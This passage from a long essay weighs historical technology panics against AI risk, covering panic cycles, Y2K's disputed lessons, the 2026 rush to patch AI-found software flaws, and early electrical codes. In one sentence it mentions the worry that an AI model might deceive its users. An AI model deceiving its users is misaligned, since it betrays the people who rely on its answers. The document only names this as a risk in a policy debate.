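These writers want roughly the same policy: let companies develop and sell AI by default, and regulate harms once they have been demonstrated. Grady and Castro asked lawmakers to "hit pause" on new laws aimed at generative AI until the last phase of the cycle. Weiss-Blatt and her co-authors want policy to address "actual harms, not hypothetical ones." According to Guzman's *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world,’* (2023), Andreessen would let companies build AI as fast as they like but stop the large ones from using regulation to shut out competitors. ITIF's *AI Is Much More Evolutionary Than Revolutionary* (2025) argues that AI has developed gradually over a long history, which does not justify stringent rules.

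The best reason for this policy is that fear can also do damage. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues argue that fear of nuclear weapons spread to nuclear power and held back a cheap source of energy for decades, and that closing nuclear plants causes more deaths than it prevents. They also cite the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who in 1951 thought human life might end by the close of the century unless a single world government took control of the major weapons. Countries ignored the proposal and people survived. His warning is a more relevant precedent for AI than jazz, because he was worried about extinction and his remedy could have led to a global tyranny. But governments negotiated test bans, inspections and a treaty against proliferation rather than simply waiting for proof of harm from nuclear weapons.

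A rule that waits for proof works well when the harm starts small and people can undo it. If a chatbot gives bad legal advice, a court can punish the company, and the company can improve the next version. The rule works much worse for harms that are slow to appear or impossible to reverse. Collingridge's problem applies even to moderate cases. Britain tried to keep children off pornographic websites long after internet access had become widespread, and Orben notes that this meant building databases of extremely sensitive personal information.

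### How well the cycle is supported

Grady and Castro say that fear rises, peaks and falls, but they don't measure it. To do so, they would need a rule for choosing technologies and, for each one, a count of alarmed articles or a series of opinion polls over many years. Their evidence of fear is mostly quotations and newspaper clippings. Old newspapers contain absurd quotations about almost anything, and a clipping can't show how many readers agreed with it.

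The phases also have no fixed length. Grady and Castro date the height of hysteria over books to between 1863 and 1897, about four centuries after Gutenberg, and the height of hysteria over films to the 1920s, roughly 30 years after their invention. A lawmaker who agrees to wait for the last phase can't know whether that will take years or generations. Continued alarm can't count against the theory either, because under the theory it only means that the panic isn't over yet. Weiss-Blatt and her co-authors predicted in 2024 that the "doomsaying" would lose its dominance at some point, but columnists were still writing against it more than two years later.

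Part of the pattern has some empirical support. *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous* reports that personal experience with a new technology makes people less likely to believe that it corrupts the young. This helps explain why each generation fears a different medium. It doesn't show that the fears are mistaken, because people also get used to things that harm them, such as the leaded petrol that millions grew up with.

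*When AI ethicists shoot from the hip* describes "privacy panic cycles" over technologies from early portable cameras to drones, in which concern faded as societies adapted. It draws the suitably modest conclusion that at least some worries about AI may fade in the same way.

### The alarms that were right

Andreessen relies on the Pessimists Archive, a website that collects old warnings about new technology. A guest essay in the Daily Maverick, a South African newspaper, describes old articles about typewriters, radio, cars and air travel, with the alarmist passages highlighted, and finds them all "amusing in hindsight." A collection like this will tend to miss the warnings that came true, because those are not amusing. The literary scholar Alan Jacobs, who published a critically annotated copy of Andreessen's essay, asks whether anyone has ever correctly predicted bad results from a technology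 and, if so, where those people are in the archive.

Fears that proved justified are easy to find in the history of other products. Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported in 1898 that asbestos dust was injuring workers, but Britain did not ban the last common form of asbestos until 1999. In the 1920s the physician Alice Hamilton warned that lead in petrol would poison the public, and drivers went on using leaded petrol for most of the century. In 1960 Frances Kelsey of the US Food and Drug Administration refused to approve the sedative thalidomide because the company had not shown that it was safe. In countries that did allow it, thousands of babies were born with malformed limbs. Kelsey had no proof of that harm when she refused approval, so a policy of regulating only proven harms would have allowed the drug to be sold.

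Grady and Castro use the same three cases to dismiss a comparison between AI and nuclear war, but books, records and films tell us very little about whether that comparison holds. They might answer that they were writing about creative media, where failures don't kill people. That would be reasonable if their advice covered only AI art and music, but it goes further. A sample of only asbestos, lead and thalidomide would be equally lopsided in the other direction. None of this settles how much a fair count of false alarms should lower anyone's estimate of the danger.

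Some warnings were true even for creative media. Musicians in the late 1920s feared that sound films would put them out of work, and cinemas did dismiss their orchestras. The composer John Philip Sousa predicted that recorded music would ruin amateur singing, but he also complained that companies were copying composers' work without paying. Grady and Castro call the complaint about payment legitimate. Congress addressed it in the Copyright Act of 1909, which gave composers a royalty on each recording. The fear of recorded music lasted long after that, and if Congress had waited for the last phase of the panic, composers would have gone unpaid for decades.

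Grady and Castro say that when feared harms failed to appear, it was often because "society and markets" had adapted to reduce the risk. Adaptation can include new laws, so its past success is a poor reason to stop passing them.

### Warnings from the people who built AI

The fear of AI also differs from the classic panics because some of the people who helped to build AI share it. Preston was a paediatrician and Wertham a psychiatrist, and neither had helped to build what they feared. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio developed much of the technology behind today's AI. Hinton has said that humanity may be "just a passing phase in the evolution of intelligence," and Bengio has said that with an existential risk "we may have one chance, and that's it." According to Orben, people in a moral panic usually fear for some other group, such as children, and the critics consider themselves immune,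 whereas Hinton and Bengio think they are in danger too.

Weiss-Blatt and colleagues concede that the alarm over AI is unprecedented. They point out that nobody blamed Mark Zuckerberg for wiping out humanity, even when criticism of Facebook was at its worst. This is hard to reconcile with Grady and Castro's lesson that this time is not different. The unprecedented alarm could mean that the danger is being exaggerated more than usual, or that the danger is greater than usual.

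Experts disagree about the danger of AI, so expertise alone can't settle the question. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award, computing's highest award, with Hinton and Bengio, thinks their fears are wrong. Someone who knows how to train a neural network may also be a poor judge of how governments and companies will respond to it. And researchers may sign statements that are more alarming than their own views. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for six months. Two researchers, Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, interviewed some of the early signatories and found that most did not expect the apocalypse that parts of the letter described. One signatory, Moshe Vardi, "disagreed with almost every line." This is a good reason not to assume that everyone who signed the letter expected catastrophe.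 It applies less to the Center for AI Safety's statement two months later, because its single sentence contains little to agree with except the danger of extinction.

### Who gains from alarm

Sceptics reply that insiders have their own reasons to sound the alarm. Pitcher (2026), in *AI alarmism is all too human*, says that whenever AI drops out of the news, somebody from the industry announces that it will kill us all. CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom* similarly says that companies and commentators use the public's taste for apocalypse to get attention.

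Weiss-Blatt and her co-authors distinguish two motives for promoting fear of AI. In "AI Panic Marketing," a company describes its product as dangerously powerful and presents itself as the one that can control it. François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, said that if you want people to think your work is powerful, "it's a good idea to make them fear it." In "Panic-as-a-Business," nonprofits and researchers depend on donors who worry about extinction. Weiss-Blatt and her co-authors say the main donor, Open Philanthropy, had spent nearly half a billion dollars on the field.

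Andreessen borrows the terms "Baptists" and "bootleggers" from American Prohibition. Baptists sincerely wanted alcohol banned, and bootleggers made money from the ban. He thinks the chief executives who ask for AI regulation are bootleggers who hope licences will keep out start-ups, and that the sincere campaigners help hide this motive.

There is probably some truth in the bootlegger theory. It fits executives who warn about their own products, but it fits Hinton poorly, since he left a senior job at Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. The theory also predicts that big AI companies will push for strict rules, yet the light regulation that the American hosts wanted at the G20 largely suited those companies.

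People who call the alarm a panic also have interests. Andreessen's firm invests in AI start-ups, which gain from light regulation. Neither side's motives can show how dangerous AI is, and Andreessen makes the same point when he writes that both Baptists and bootleggers deserve an answer "on their merits."

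## The Y2K bug: averted disaster or false alarm

Y2K is harder to dismiss as a panic than the fears about radio or comic books, because the programmers who warned about it could show people the fault in the code. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs in the late 1990s, and very little went wrong on January 1, 2000. People still disagree about whether the repairs prevented a disaster or no disaster was coming. People who cite Y2K in arguments about AI have usually assumed one answer or the other.

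### Two missing digits

Many older programs stored a year as its last two digits, so 1965 became 65. To find a person's age, such a program subtracted the year of birth from the current year. In 1999 this worked for someone born in 1965, because 99 − 65 is 34. In 2000 the program would calculate 00 − 65 and get −65 instead of 35.

The effect depended on the program. One that checked whether applicants were over 18 would reject this person, while one that ignored minus signs would treat the 35-year-old as a pensioner. The historian Zachary Loeb (2026) explains in *New Initials, Old Issues* that some systems would keep running despite the error, some would save the wrong figures and corrupt their records, and some would stop altogether. It was almost impossible to predict which would happen to a particular system.

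Programmers had shortened years to two digits to save computer memory, which was very expensive in the 1950s and 1960s. The Senate committee report *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem* says they expected the problem to disappear as owners replaced their machines and software. But the practice continued, and American technical standards allowed it. In the earliest published warning Loeb found, from 1971, Robert Bemer advised "extreme caution" with two-digit years. In 1979 he wrote more plainly that a program "may fail from ambiguity in the year 2000." Most of the repair work began around 1995.

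### The repairs

Organisations first had to find out which computer systems they owned, because many had no accurate list. The US Defense Department did not know how many of its systems were critical. Programmers then had to search the code for dates, which in a large bank could mean reading millions of lines.

The best repair was to store all four digits of the year. Where a system lacked the memory for that, programmers could add a rule for guessing the century. An article in The Conversation describes a program that reads 00 to 50 as years in the 2000s and 51 to 99 as years in the 1900s. In 2000, this program correctly calculates that someone born in 1965 is 35. But it reads a birth year of 1948, stored as 48, as 2048 and calculates an age of minus 48. Programmers therefore had to choose a dividing year that suited their data, and two systems with different dividing years could place the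 same two-digit year in different centuries. After each change, testers set the clock forward on a copy of the system to check that it still worked.

Chips built into other machines, such as lifts and medical devices, were harder to fix because nobody could easily rewrite them. Much of the early alarm was about these chips. In late 1998 and early 1999, analysts expected 2 to 3 percent of them to fail. By the last quarter of 1999, test results had cut the forecast to 0.001 percent, according to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000). For every million chips, the number of expected failures fell from 20,000 to 30,000 down to 10.

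Companies also had to worry about each other's computers, since a bank with perfect software still needs telephones and electricity. The phone companies checked on the power companies, the banks checked on the phone companies, and they published what they found. Congress helped in 1998 by limiting the liability of companies that disclosed Y2K information in good faith.

### What the work cost

In early January 2000, Scientific American's *Y2What?* put the cost of Y2K at more than $100 billion in the United States and more than $250 billion worldwide. The Commerce Department similarly estimated that American government and business had spent about $100 billion, including a little over $8 billion by the federal government. Private analysts gave higher estimates, such as the Gartner Group's $150 billion to $225 billion for the United States.

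There is no official total for the worldwide cost of Y2K. The Senate committee quoted estimates of $320 billion from a market research company and $500 billion from a *Newsweek* journalist, but thought the true cost might never be known. Many organisations had just assumed a cost of one dollar per line of code.

Some of this money would have gone on computers anyway. The Commerce Department noted that companies were partly buying new equipment earlier than they otherwise would have, and much of the spending came from existing technology budgets. The cost of Y2K alone was therefore lower than these totals, though nobody has worked out by how much.

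### What failed in January 2000

The Senate committee collected reports of hundreds of faults, mostly from news services, but could not verify each one. A Defense Department satellite-based intelligence system failed shortly after midnight Greenwich time. Seven American nuclear power plants had minor faults, none in a safety system. Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people, was one day late in paying out $50 million. In Delaware 800 slot machines shut down, and in Omaha a federal building's security doors froze open. The Navajo Nation's police lost seven of their eight dispatch servers and worked by hand until January 19.

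Some of the faults on the list happened where a business had not installed a repair. Shops that had skipped a free upgrade to their card-payment software charged customers twice, and a small trucking firm in Portland that had not upgraded its accounting program could not open its accounts. These cases show that the bug was real and that the repairs worked, but also that a business could miss the repair and survive.

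The second kind of problem came from the repairs. In Milwaukee the telephone company updated its directory software for Y2K, and the new version put so many errors into the government listings that the company had to reprint them. In Manatee County, Florida, 20,000 customers got their utility bills a month late after date fixes went wrong.

### The argument that Y2K was overblown

In *Y2K*, a blog post written 25 years later, the Australian economist John Quiggin looks back on the dispute. He was one of the few people who had predicted a quiet New Year, a group others called the "Pollyannas". They agreed that organisations should repair any critical system that depended on exact dates. For everything else they recommended "fix on failure", waiting for a fault to appear and then correcting it, as people do with most software bugs.

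Quiggin had a good reason for his prediction. Many programs deal with future dates, so they would meet the year 2000 early, and the Gartner Group expected about 30 percent of failures to happen before January. As 1999 went on without a serious failure, the Pollyannas concluded that little would happen even to those who had done nothing. Most experts expected the unprepared to have serious problems. Governments advised travellers to avoid countries such as Italy and Russia, which seemed badly prepared, and withdrew some embassy staff. People also expected many small businesses to fail, but neither these failures nor the expected trouble abroad happened.

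He thinks the mistake was to treat every organisation like a bank. At the time he sat on the board of a public body that mainly produced reports and had no systems that depended on dates, yet the official advice was to check everything, including the microwave ovens. He also complains that hardly anyone seriously researched whether the spending was worth it.

Quiggin writes that the American report on Y2K concluded that "fix on failure" had been right for small businesses, but the main text of the Senate committee's final report contains no such conclusion. His argument does not depend on it, because he can cite the small businesses themselves as evidence.

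### The argument that disaster was averted

The Senate committee subtitled its final report "Crisis Averted" and judged the spending necessary. The White House council that led the American effort published its final report in March 2000. The IT Law Wiki describes that report as a review of the efforts to ensure a "successful transition". Both bodies had spent the previous years urging people to do the work, so neither was a neutral judge of whether it had been needed.

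The committee also based its argument partly on what people knew at the time. It said testimony in 1998 and early 1999 had shown that the risks of inaction were too serious for a smaller effort. That judgment can be right even if the danger turned out to be small, just as it can be sensible to insure a house that never burns down.

The faults that programmers found while testing are better evidence. The emergency telephone system in Charlotte, North Carolina, broke down during a Y2K test three days before the new year. In a comment on Quiggin's post, a software engineer who had worked on medical laboratory systems recalled finding faults that would have affected a company serving millions of patients in Queensland. He wrote that if all the blood-testing machines had failed together, urgent samples would have spoiled while staff dealt with the backlog.

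Quiggin replied that such cases confirmed his point, since he had always accepted that critical systems needed repair. So he and the programmers mostly disagree about how many less important systems should also have been repaired. They also disagree about some examples. When another commenter mentioned the mess that wrong tax calculations would have made, Quiggin answered that such calculations go wrong all the time and people correct them afterwards.

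"Fix on failure" assumes that faults arrive at a rate people can handle. Ordinary bugs appear one at a time, but Y2K would have set off many on the same day, in systems that relied on one another. According to The Conversation's article, this was the main danger, because failures could spread between systems and their number would slow recovery. Nobody can say how bad this would have been, because programmers repaired most of the large systems beforehand.

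### Countries that did little

South Korea and Russia are the usual examples of countries that did little about Y2K and came to no harm. If unrepaired computers were so dangerous, these countries should have had serious trouble. The American experts who expected this were wrong. The Senate committee admitted it was somewhat surprised and offered several explanations.

Some countries had done more than outsiders realised, much of it in the last two months of 1999. In December 1998 about 120 countries sent delegates to a United Nations meeting on Y2K, and John Koskinen, who led the White House effort, thought that half the delegates didn't know why they were there. Six months later more than 170 countries sent delegates, and nearly all had begun serious work. Late starters could use the tools and experience of countries that had started earlier. Multinational companies repaired their own offices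 abroad and pressed the host countries to prepare. Software companies also sent the same corrected versions to customers everywhere. The Conversation's article argues that the work of those who prepared therefore protected others too.

Other countries avoided repairing the code by turning their computers' clocks back, which postponed the problem, or by switching equipment to manual operation. A country with few computers could do this more easily than the United States, which had a quarter of the world's computers.

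Some of the trouble also went unreported. On the official international website, 32 countries, including Britain, Germany and Australia, reported no incidents, although reliable news services had reported many there. Senator Bob Bennett, who chaired the committee, said many people abroad "were simply embarrassed about their Y2K problems," according to Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*. Embarrassment could explain why billing errors went unreported, but a country could hardly have hidden the collapse of its power grid.

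An unprepared country could therefore get through January 2000 without a catastrophe, but this doesn't show what would have happened in the United States without repairs, because countries differed in how many computers they had and how much they relied on them. Some of the committee's explanations also support Quiggin's argument. If a country could do the essential work in two months with borrowed tools, or run its power stations by hand for a few days, then the countries that started early may have spent more than they needed to.

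Small businesses and schools in rich countries make a better test, because they shared the power grid, banks and telephone network of the organisations that did prepare. Their experience suggests that much of the checking in offices without critical systems was unnecessary. It is weak evidence about banks and hospitals, which had far more complicated software and more to lose.

### The preparedness paradox

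Y2K is hard to judge because January 2000 would have been quiet whether repairs had averted a real danger or there had never been one, a problem known as the preparedness paradox.

If a country repaired its computers thoroughly, a quiet January is only weak evidence that the danger was never real, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a person in 1999 gives even odds that unrepaired computers would cause serious disruption. If the danger is real, thorough repairs give the country a 90 percent chance of a quiet January. If it isn't, a quiet January is certain. A quiet January should then lower the person's estimate that the danger was real from 50 percent to about 47 percent. If the country instead repaired nothing, so that a real danger would leave only a 20 percent chance of a quiet January, the estimate should fall to about 17 percent. Quiggin's unprepared countries are therefore important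 to the argument, and so is whether they were really unprepared.

The paradox also means that officials get little political credit for prevention. A programmer commenting as Rhys on Quiggin's post wrote that newspapers criticize officials for wasting money if they prepare and nothing happens, and for lacking foresight if they don't prepare and something does. Quiggin agreed. The Conversation's article adds that climate change deniers and opponents of vaccination cite Y2K as proof that nobody should trust experts.

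Anyone can defend a useless precaution by saying that the disaster would have happened without it, so a claim that prevention worked needs other evidence that the danger was real. In the case of Y2K, testers found faults, and some shops that skipped the upgrade charged people twice. This is good evidence that the bug could have caused widespread disruption, but much weaker evidence that it could have caused society to collapse.

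### Y2K as a failed prophecy about AI

Sceptics compare AI to Y2K because technical experts, and not just worried parents, raised the alarm. The title of Kenneth Smith's November 2026 op-ed, *The A.I. scare is the new Y2K, a new perspective*, sounds dismissive, but the line beneath it says that the country "needs to modernize, but safely", a position that almost anyone who had worked on Y2K could have taken.

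Lawson (2026) argues more broadly in *The Day After 2* that people in cyber policy have followed the same failed script for thirty years. They treat catastrophe as inevitable, assume that the public will panic and expect Washington to act only afterwards. News organisations then treat the experts' worry as evidence for the threat. AI companies have been rehearsing for the aftermath of a major disaster, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, power or water, and reportedly expect one within 6 to 12 months.

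Y2K is a weak example of failed prophecy, because the officials who knew most about it did not predict a collapse. In *Year 2000 Recession?* (1998), the economist Ed Yardeni took "Prepare for the worst. Hope for the best." as his motto, and bookshops sold far more alarming titles. But by early 1999 the Senate committee expected only "a bump in the road" for Americans, according to Internet Scout's *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*, a summary of the committee's first report. That November, Koskinen told Congress that the country's power, telephone, financial and main transport networks would cope, according to International Information Programs' *Y2K Council Chairman Koskinen on Year-end Preparations* (1999). President Bill Clinton expected "no major national breakdowns", as CBS News' *Clinton Y2K Concerns* reported.

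The officials were wrong about other countries, and the analysts had been wrong about the chips. Sceptics about AI can fairly cite both as failures of expert judgment. But the forecast for the chips improved only because engineers tested them. The sensible lesson for AI would be to test frightening claims before acting on the most extreme ones, not to ignore them. One case cannot settle whether a record of failed predictions should lower anyone's estimate of the danger from AI.

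The fixed date also makes Y2K a poor comparison for sceptics of AI risk. Everyone could see on 1 January 2000 that the worst predictions had failed. Most warnings about AI have no date, so the absence of a catastrophe so far is weaker evidence against them. This is partly the fault of those who give the warnings, since a prediction without a date is hard to refute. The forecast that Lawson criticises is an exception, because people will know by October 2027 whether it was right.

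### Y2K as a successful precaution

Supporters of AI safety work can cite Y2K as a disaster averted. Engineers warned of a danger that had not yet caused a disaster, governments and companies spent heavily on it, rival firms shared what they learned, and the disaster did not happen. On this reading, people who laugh at the Y2K warnings have learned the wrong lesson, and governments should pay for AI safety without waiting for a catastrophe to prove the need.

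The Y2K comparison is good evidence that acting before a disaster can be worthwhile. It is much weaker evidence that the same approach will work for AI, because the Y2K programmers had advantages that AI researchers lack.

Programmers working on Y2K knew what the fault was. They could check whether code used two-digit years, and easily confirm that 00 − 65 gives the wrong age for someone born in 1965. Researchers who worry that an AI model might deceive its users can't look up the line of code responsible, and they disagree about how likely such behaviour is.

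Programmers knew how to fix the Y2K bug. The work was tedious and expensive, but adding money and people got more of it done. By contrast, nobody knows how to make a highly capable AI system reliably do what its developers intend, so a government that spent $100 billion on AI safety could not be sure that the resulting systems would be safe.

Everyone faced the same Y2K deadline, and lobbying could not move it. Managers could not put off the work for another year, and companies lost no ground to competitors by doing it, because their competitors had to do it too. An AI company, by contrast, may fall behind if it delays a model for safety work and a rival doesn't.

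AI risk also differs from Y2K because companies compete to build more capable AI systems and criminals look for harmful uses of them. Nobody, including foreign governments, was trying to make the Y2K bug worse, and no company earned money by doing so.

These differences all make AI the harder problem, so they don't support the sceptics either. If Y2K was a real danger, it was an unusually easy one to prevent. Supporters of AI safety need separate evidence that AI is dangerous, because the successful repair of date fields doesn't show that it is.

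### Y2K and dull dependence on infrastructure

Loeb uses Y2K for a third purpose, to show how people come to depend on computers they never see. He doesn't think it shows whether AI will end the world. In the late 1990s, a person who had never touched a computer still needed the ones at the power company, the bank and the hospital. For this reason, Clinton's advisers described Y2K as an infrastructure problem. A 1998 presidential directive warned that such systems created "new vulnerabilities" as they became more automated and interlinked.

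Loeb expects people to become dependent on AI, as they did on the software affected by the Y2K bug. Banks, telephone companies and the oil and gas industry are already adopting AI to save money, much as programmers once shortened years to two digits to save memory. Even people who refuse to use chatbots may soon depend on AI, and on choices made by people they have never heard of. Loeb asks which of today's harmless-looking technical standards might cause trouble in thirty years.

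The four differences weaken this use of Y2K less than the other two. Dependence on hidden systems doesn't require a fixed date or an enemy, and Loeb doesn't promise that anyone will know how to fix them. The lack of a date even makes his worry more serious, because Y2K's deadline forced organisations to list their systems, often for the first time, and nothing comparable is forcing them to list where they use AI.

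Loeb is less convincing when he suggests that attention to extinction might distract people from these duller dangers, because Y2K offers little evidence of that. The books that predicted the end of civilisation were wrong, but the engineer who commented on laboratory software thought the public panic had probably been necessary to get money for the repairs.

### The rush to patch software in 2026

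The closest match for Y2K in 2026 is the effort to repair flaws that AI has found in ordinary software. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that since April, when Anthropic introduced a model called Claude Mythos Preview, AI systems have been finding flaws faster than companies and governments can fix them. The number of flaws made public in 2026 passed 100,000 on November 13, more than twice the total for all of 2025. Microsoft repaired a record 622 flaws in one monthly update.

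As in the 1990s, organisations have had to hire people for the work. Bank of America brought in 1,000 temporary security consultants to work through patches for flaws that Mythos had found (Kobie, 2026, *Bank of America hired 1,000 security consultants to address Mythos-spotted flaws*). They joined about 3,000 of the bank's own technical staff (Faridi, 2026, *Bank Of America Engages Contractors To Address Software Weaknesses*). The Senate committee warned in 2000 that Y2K repairs had given outsiders sudden access to systems that only trusted employees had used before. Bank of America has the same problem with its contractors.

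Repairs have again caused failures. In the Associated Press report *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) describe a week in November when computer faults hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency (NSA). They don't mention Y2K, but the NSA's outage resembles what happened to the telephone directory in Milwaukee. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, said the NSA's outage happened because some systems did "not come back up" after staff patched flaws in PHP, a language that runs websites around the world. The evidence that repairs caused the other outages is weaker. Microsoft blamed a hidden defect in an earlier network fix, without saying what the fix was for, and the government said it had no sign that the outages were connected.

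Some people also reacted as they had in 1999, when websites told readers to stockpile food and petrol. Mathis (2026) reports in *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?* that the cluster of outages set off panic-buying. Commentators also gave the flood of flaws frightening names. Hendrix and Faler counted 25, including "Vulnpocalypse" and "Patchmageddon". Lindsey Cerkovnik, then a US cybersecurity official, objected that joke names and talk of an unsolvable problem make it harder for people to act on a real danger.

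Two of the four differences nearly disappear here. Once somebody has found a flaw, engineers know what is wrong and can usually write a patch. Both cases also involve the same kind of work, done by the same kind of people, so a manager could learn practical lessons from Y2K, such as listing the systems before starting and testing each repair before relying on it.

The other two differences remain, and having an enemy changes the advice. A published repair helped everybody in 1999, including those who had done nothing, but in 2026 it can also help attackers by showing them where the flaw was. According to Grantham-Philips and colleagues, Google has found that hackers use AI to work backwards from a security patch to the flaw and then exploit it. Organisations slow to install the patch may therefore be in more danger after its release than before. Quiggin's "fix on failure" is also much riskier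 here, because the failure may be a data theft that nobody can undo.

The work of patching flaws that AI uncovers has no end date, either. The Senate's Y2K committee could disband on February 29, 2000, because the danger had mostly passed. Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux operating system, said in November 2026 that he saw signs that the flood of patches had peaked. A few weeks earlier, Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, had predicted that AI would keep uncovering critical flaws for years and said Cloudflare already knew of more severe ones in other critical software, according to TechSpot's *AI will keep uncovering critical software flaws for years, says Cloudflare CEO* (2026).

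## Electrical codes and fire codes as arguments for regulating AI

Keeping electricity safe is ongoing work, unlike the Y2K repairs, which programmers could finish. Electricians still follow a book of wiring rules, and inspectors still check their work. Some people use this comparison to argue for regulating AI. Ridyard pointed to the wiring rules in September 2026, twelve days after Altman's G20 speech.

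People who disagree about how dangerous AI is can agree on this argument for regulating it. Kobielus, in *What Does It Mean to Certify an AI Product as Safe?*, calls the fears "seriously overblown" but still wants AI products certified, because he thinks regulated power companies and independent product tests calmed the public's earlier fear of electricity. Wittasek (2026), a fire protection engineer, takes no position in *The Car Was Sold as Freedom. AI Was Sold With a Warning* on whether the warnings about AI are right. He writes that companies sold the car, the lift and the electric light by promoting their benefits, that the fear came later from bereaved families, newspapers, judges, competitors and insurers, and that his profession grew up in between.

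The fullest version of the argument is *The Old AI*, a draft that two AI governance researchers wrote in 2022 and later posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. Neither is a historian, and one of them thinks it more likely than not that the draft contains an important error. Other sources document the main events well, though, and those events support more than one conclusion about AI.

### Wires over New York

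In the 1880s, electric companies strung wires above the streets of New York, and the wires sometimes fell on people. *The AI panic looks a lot like early criticism of electricity* (Jones, 2024) quotes an 1889 newspaper article that called them "a fearful source of death" and accused the lighting companies of caring only about their purses. That October, several thousand New Yorkers watched a man die on the wires. Thomas Edison put the number of deaths from the wires at nearly a hundred. Most of the dead had worked for lighting or telegraph companies, but some were pedestrians.

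The city ordered the companies to put their wires underground, and some of them sued to stop the order but lost. *The Old AI* reports that most of the city's electrical system was briefly off in 1889 and 1890 during the work, and that New Yorkers celebrated the New Year mostly by candlelight and gaslight. New York refused electricity until the companies made it safer, and it is not remembered as a city that missed out.

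Some of the fear of electricity was nonsense. One expert warned that a man ringing a doorbell "might be struck dead any instant", and some New Yorkers would not have doorbell wires in their homes. Gas companies encouraged these fears, although gas lamps caused more fires and deaths than electric ones.

### Edison's campaign against alternating current

Edison had a commercial interest in the fear too. His company sold low-voltage direct current, and his rival George Westinghouse sold alternating current. A transformer can raise alternating current to a high voltage for transmission and lower it again before it enters a house. This saves a great deal of money because, at ten times the voltage, a wire carries the same power with a tenth of the current, and the energy lost as heat, which is proportional to the square of the current, falls to a hundredth. Westinghouse could therefore use thin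 wires and build his power stations far from his customers.

In 1887 the Edison Electric Light Company published a pamphlet, *A Warning*, which reprinted reports of horrible deaths from high-voltage alternating current. The next year an engineer named Harold Brown began a public campaign to have that current outlawed in New York State. *Harold P. Brown and the Executioner's Current* (Hughes, 1958) describes how Brown experimented in Edison's laboratory and killed a dog in front of an invited audience at Columbia College. Brown also arranged for the state to use Westinghouse generators for its new electric chair, then told the public that the current Westinghouse wanted to put in their homes was the one the state used to kill criminals.

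By 1890 Brown was blaming alternating current for thirty deaths. Westinghouse's agents investigated the deaths and found only one that the current might have caused. Both counts came from people with something to gain. Letters that the *New York Sun* printed in 1889 linked Brown to the Edison company, whose treasurer had asked him to send his literature to Missouri legislators.

Edison made the case under his own name in November 1889. In a telegram in *Letter from Thomas Alva Edison to North American Review*, the magazine's editor asked him to hurry, because the public would soon have "forgotten too much about the circumstances". In *The Dangers of Electric Lighting*, Edison opposed burying the wires because, he said, no insulation could hold a high-voltage current for long, so burial would only move the deaths into manholes, houses and offices. If a nitroglycerine factory endangered the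 city, he wrote, nobody would suggest putting it underground. He wanted a legal limit of 600 or 700 volts on direct current, and his "personal desire" was to ban alternating current altogether. He denied that he was arguing for a monopoly, but his own network in New York never exceeded 220 volts, so his rules would have shut down his main competitor and not affected his network.

Edison was right that alternating current was dangerous but wrong to want it banned. In 1895 it killed Franklin Pope, an engineer who had defended it in print. The engineer Elihu Thomson had also advised against it on safety grounds, until he found a protective device for the transformer, and his company began selling alternating-current systems in 1887. A ban would have prevented the alternating-current power station at Niagara Falls, which opened in 1895 and settled the argument over which current to use.

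Edison had both a commercial motive and a real danger to point to, which complicates Andreessen's distinction between sincere "Baptists" and self-interested "bootleggers". If an AI company says that models anyone can download are dangerous and asks the government to ban them, lawmakers have to examine the danger and the remedy separately, because the company could be right about one but not the other.

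### Merrill's laboratory and the first national code

Insurers had a more useful financial interest, because they paid for the fires. Earley's *125 and Counting* (2021) reports that one group of insurers found that 23 of the 65 New England mills it covered had had electrical fires. Electricians made up their own rules as they worked and rarely agreed with each other. According to Mike Holt Enterprises' *NEC* (1999), the New York Board of Fire Underwriters published the earliest predecessor of today's wiring rules in October 1881. Other insurers and organisations wrote their own, and by 1896 the United States had five electrical codes that contradicted one another.

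William Merrill, a young graduate of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, inspected wiring for insurers in Boston. He asked them to test electrical products before the public could buy them, but they refused. Builders of the 1893 Chicago World's Fair had run miles of wire close to walls of plaster and jute, and the fire insurers were considering not insuring the fair. They brought Merrill in to inspect the wiring, and insured it partly because of his work.

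Merrill then opened a small laboratory above a Chicago fire patrol station with money from insurers. It became Underwriters Laboratories (UL), and according to UL's *Our History*, it started with $350 worth of equipment. On March 24, 1894, Merrill signed its first test report, on an asbestos paper that its maker said was fireproof and did not absorb moisture. He found that it was fireproof but absorbed moisture and was no good as an insulator. The next year his team ran 75 tests on a budget of $3,000.

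Underwriters Laboratories' authorised history, *Engineering Progress* (2016), accepts that the work of the organisation and other fire experts helped to make asbestos popular in homes and schools. The testers were looking for materials that resisted fire, and asbestos did. It saved people from fires, but its dust killed people who breathed it. An AI test can fail in the same way, since an auditor who checks whether a system leaks customers' data may never check whether it can help somebody make a virus.

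In March 1896, 23 people met in New York to replace the five codes with one. They represented General Electric, Westinghouse, insurers, fire engineers, architects, street railways and telegraph companies. They took what they thought best from the American codes and from German and English rules, and sent a draft to 1,200 people in the United States and Europe for comment. The single code came out in 1897.

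The National Board of Fire Underwriters' *National Electrical Code* tells electricians to treat every wire as bare, "however well insulated", so that one insulation failure does not start a fire. Most of its other rules are very specific. The smallest rubber-covered copper wire normally allowed may carry up to 12 amperes. The metal can for oily rags in a generator room must have a self-closing lid and legs that keep it three inches off the floor.

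### A light switch, from the laboratory to the wall

Merrill's tests and the 1897 code worked together. A company with a new light switch in 1916 would apply to UL, send in samples and pay a fee whether or not the switch passed. UL's engineers would then try to make the switch fail under harsher conditions than it would meet in a house. Tests took a month on average, and about half of all products passed.

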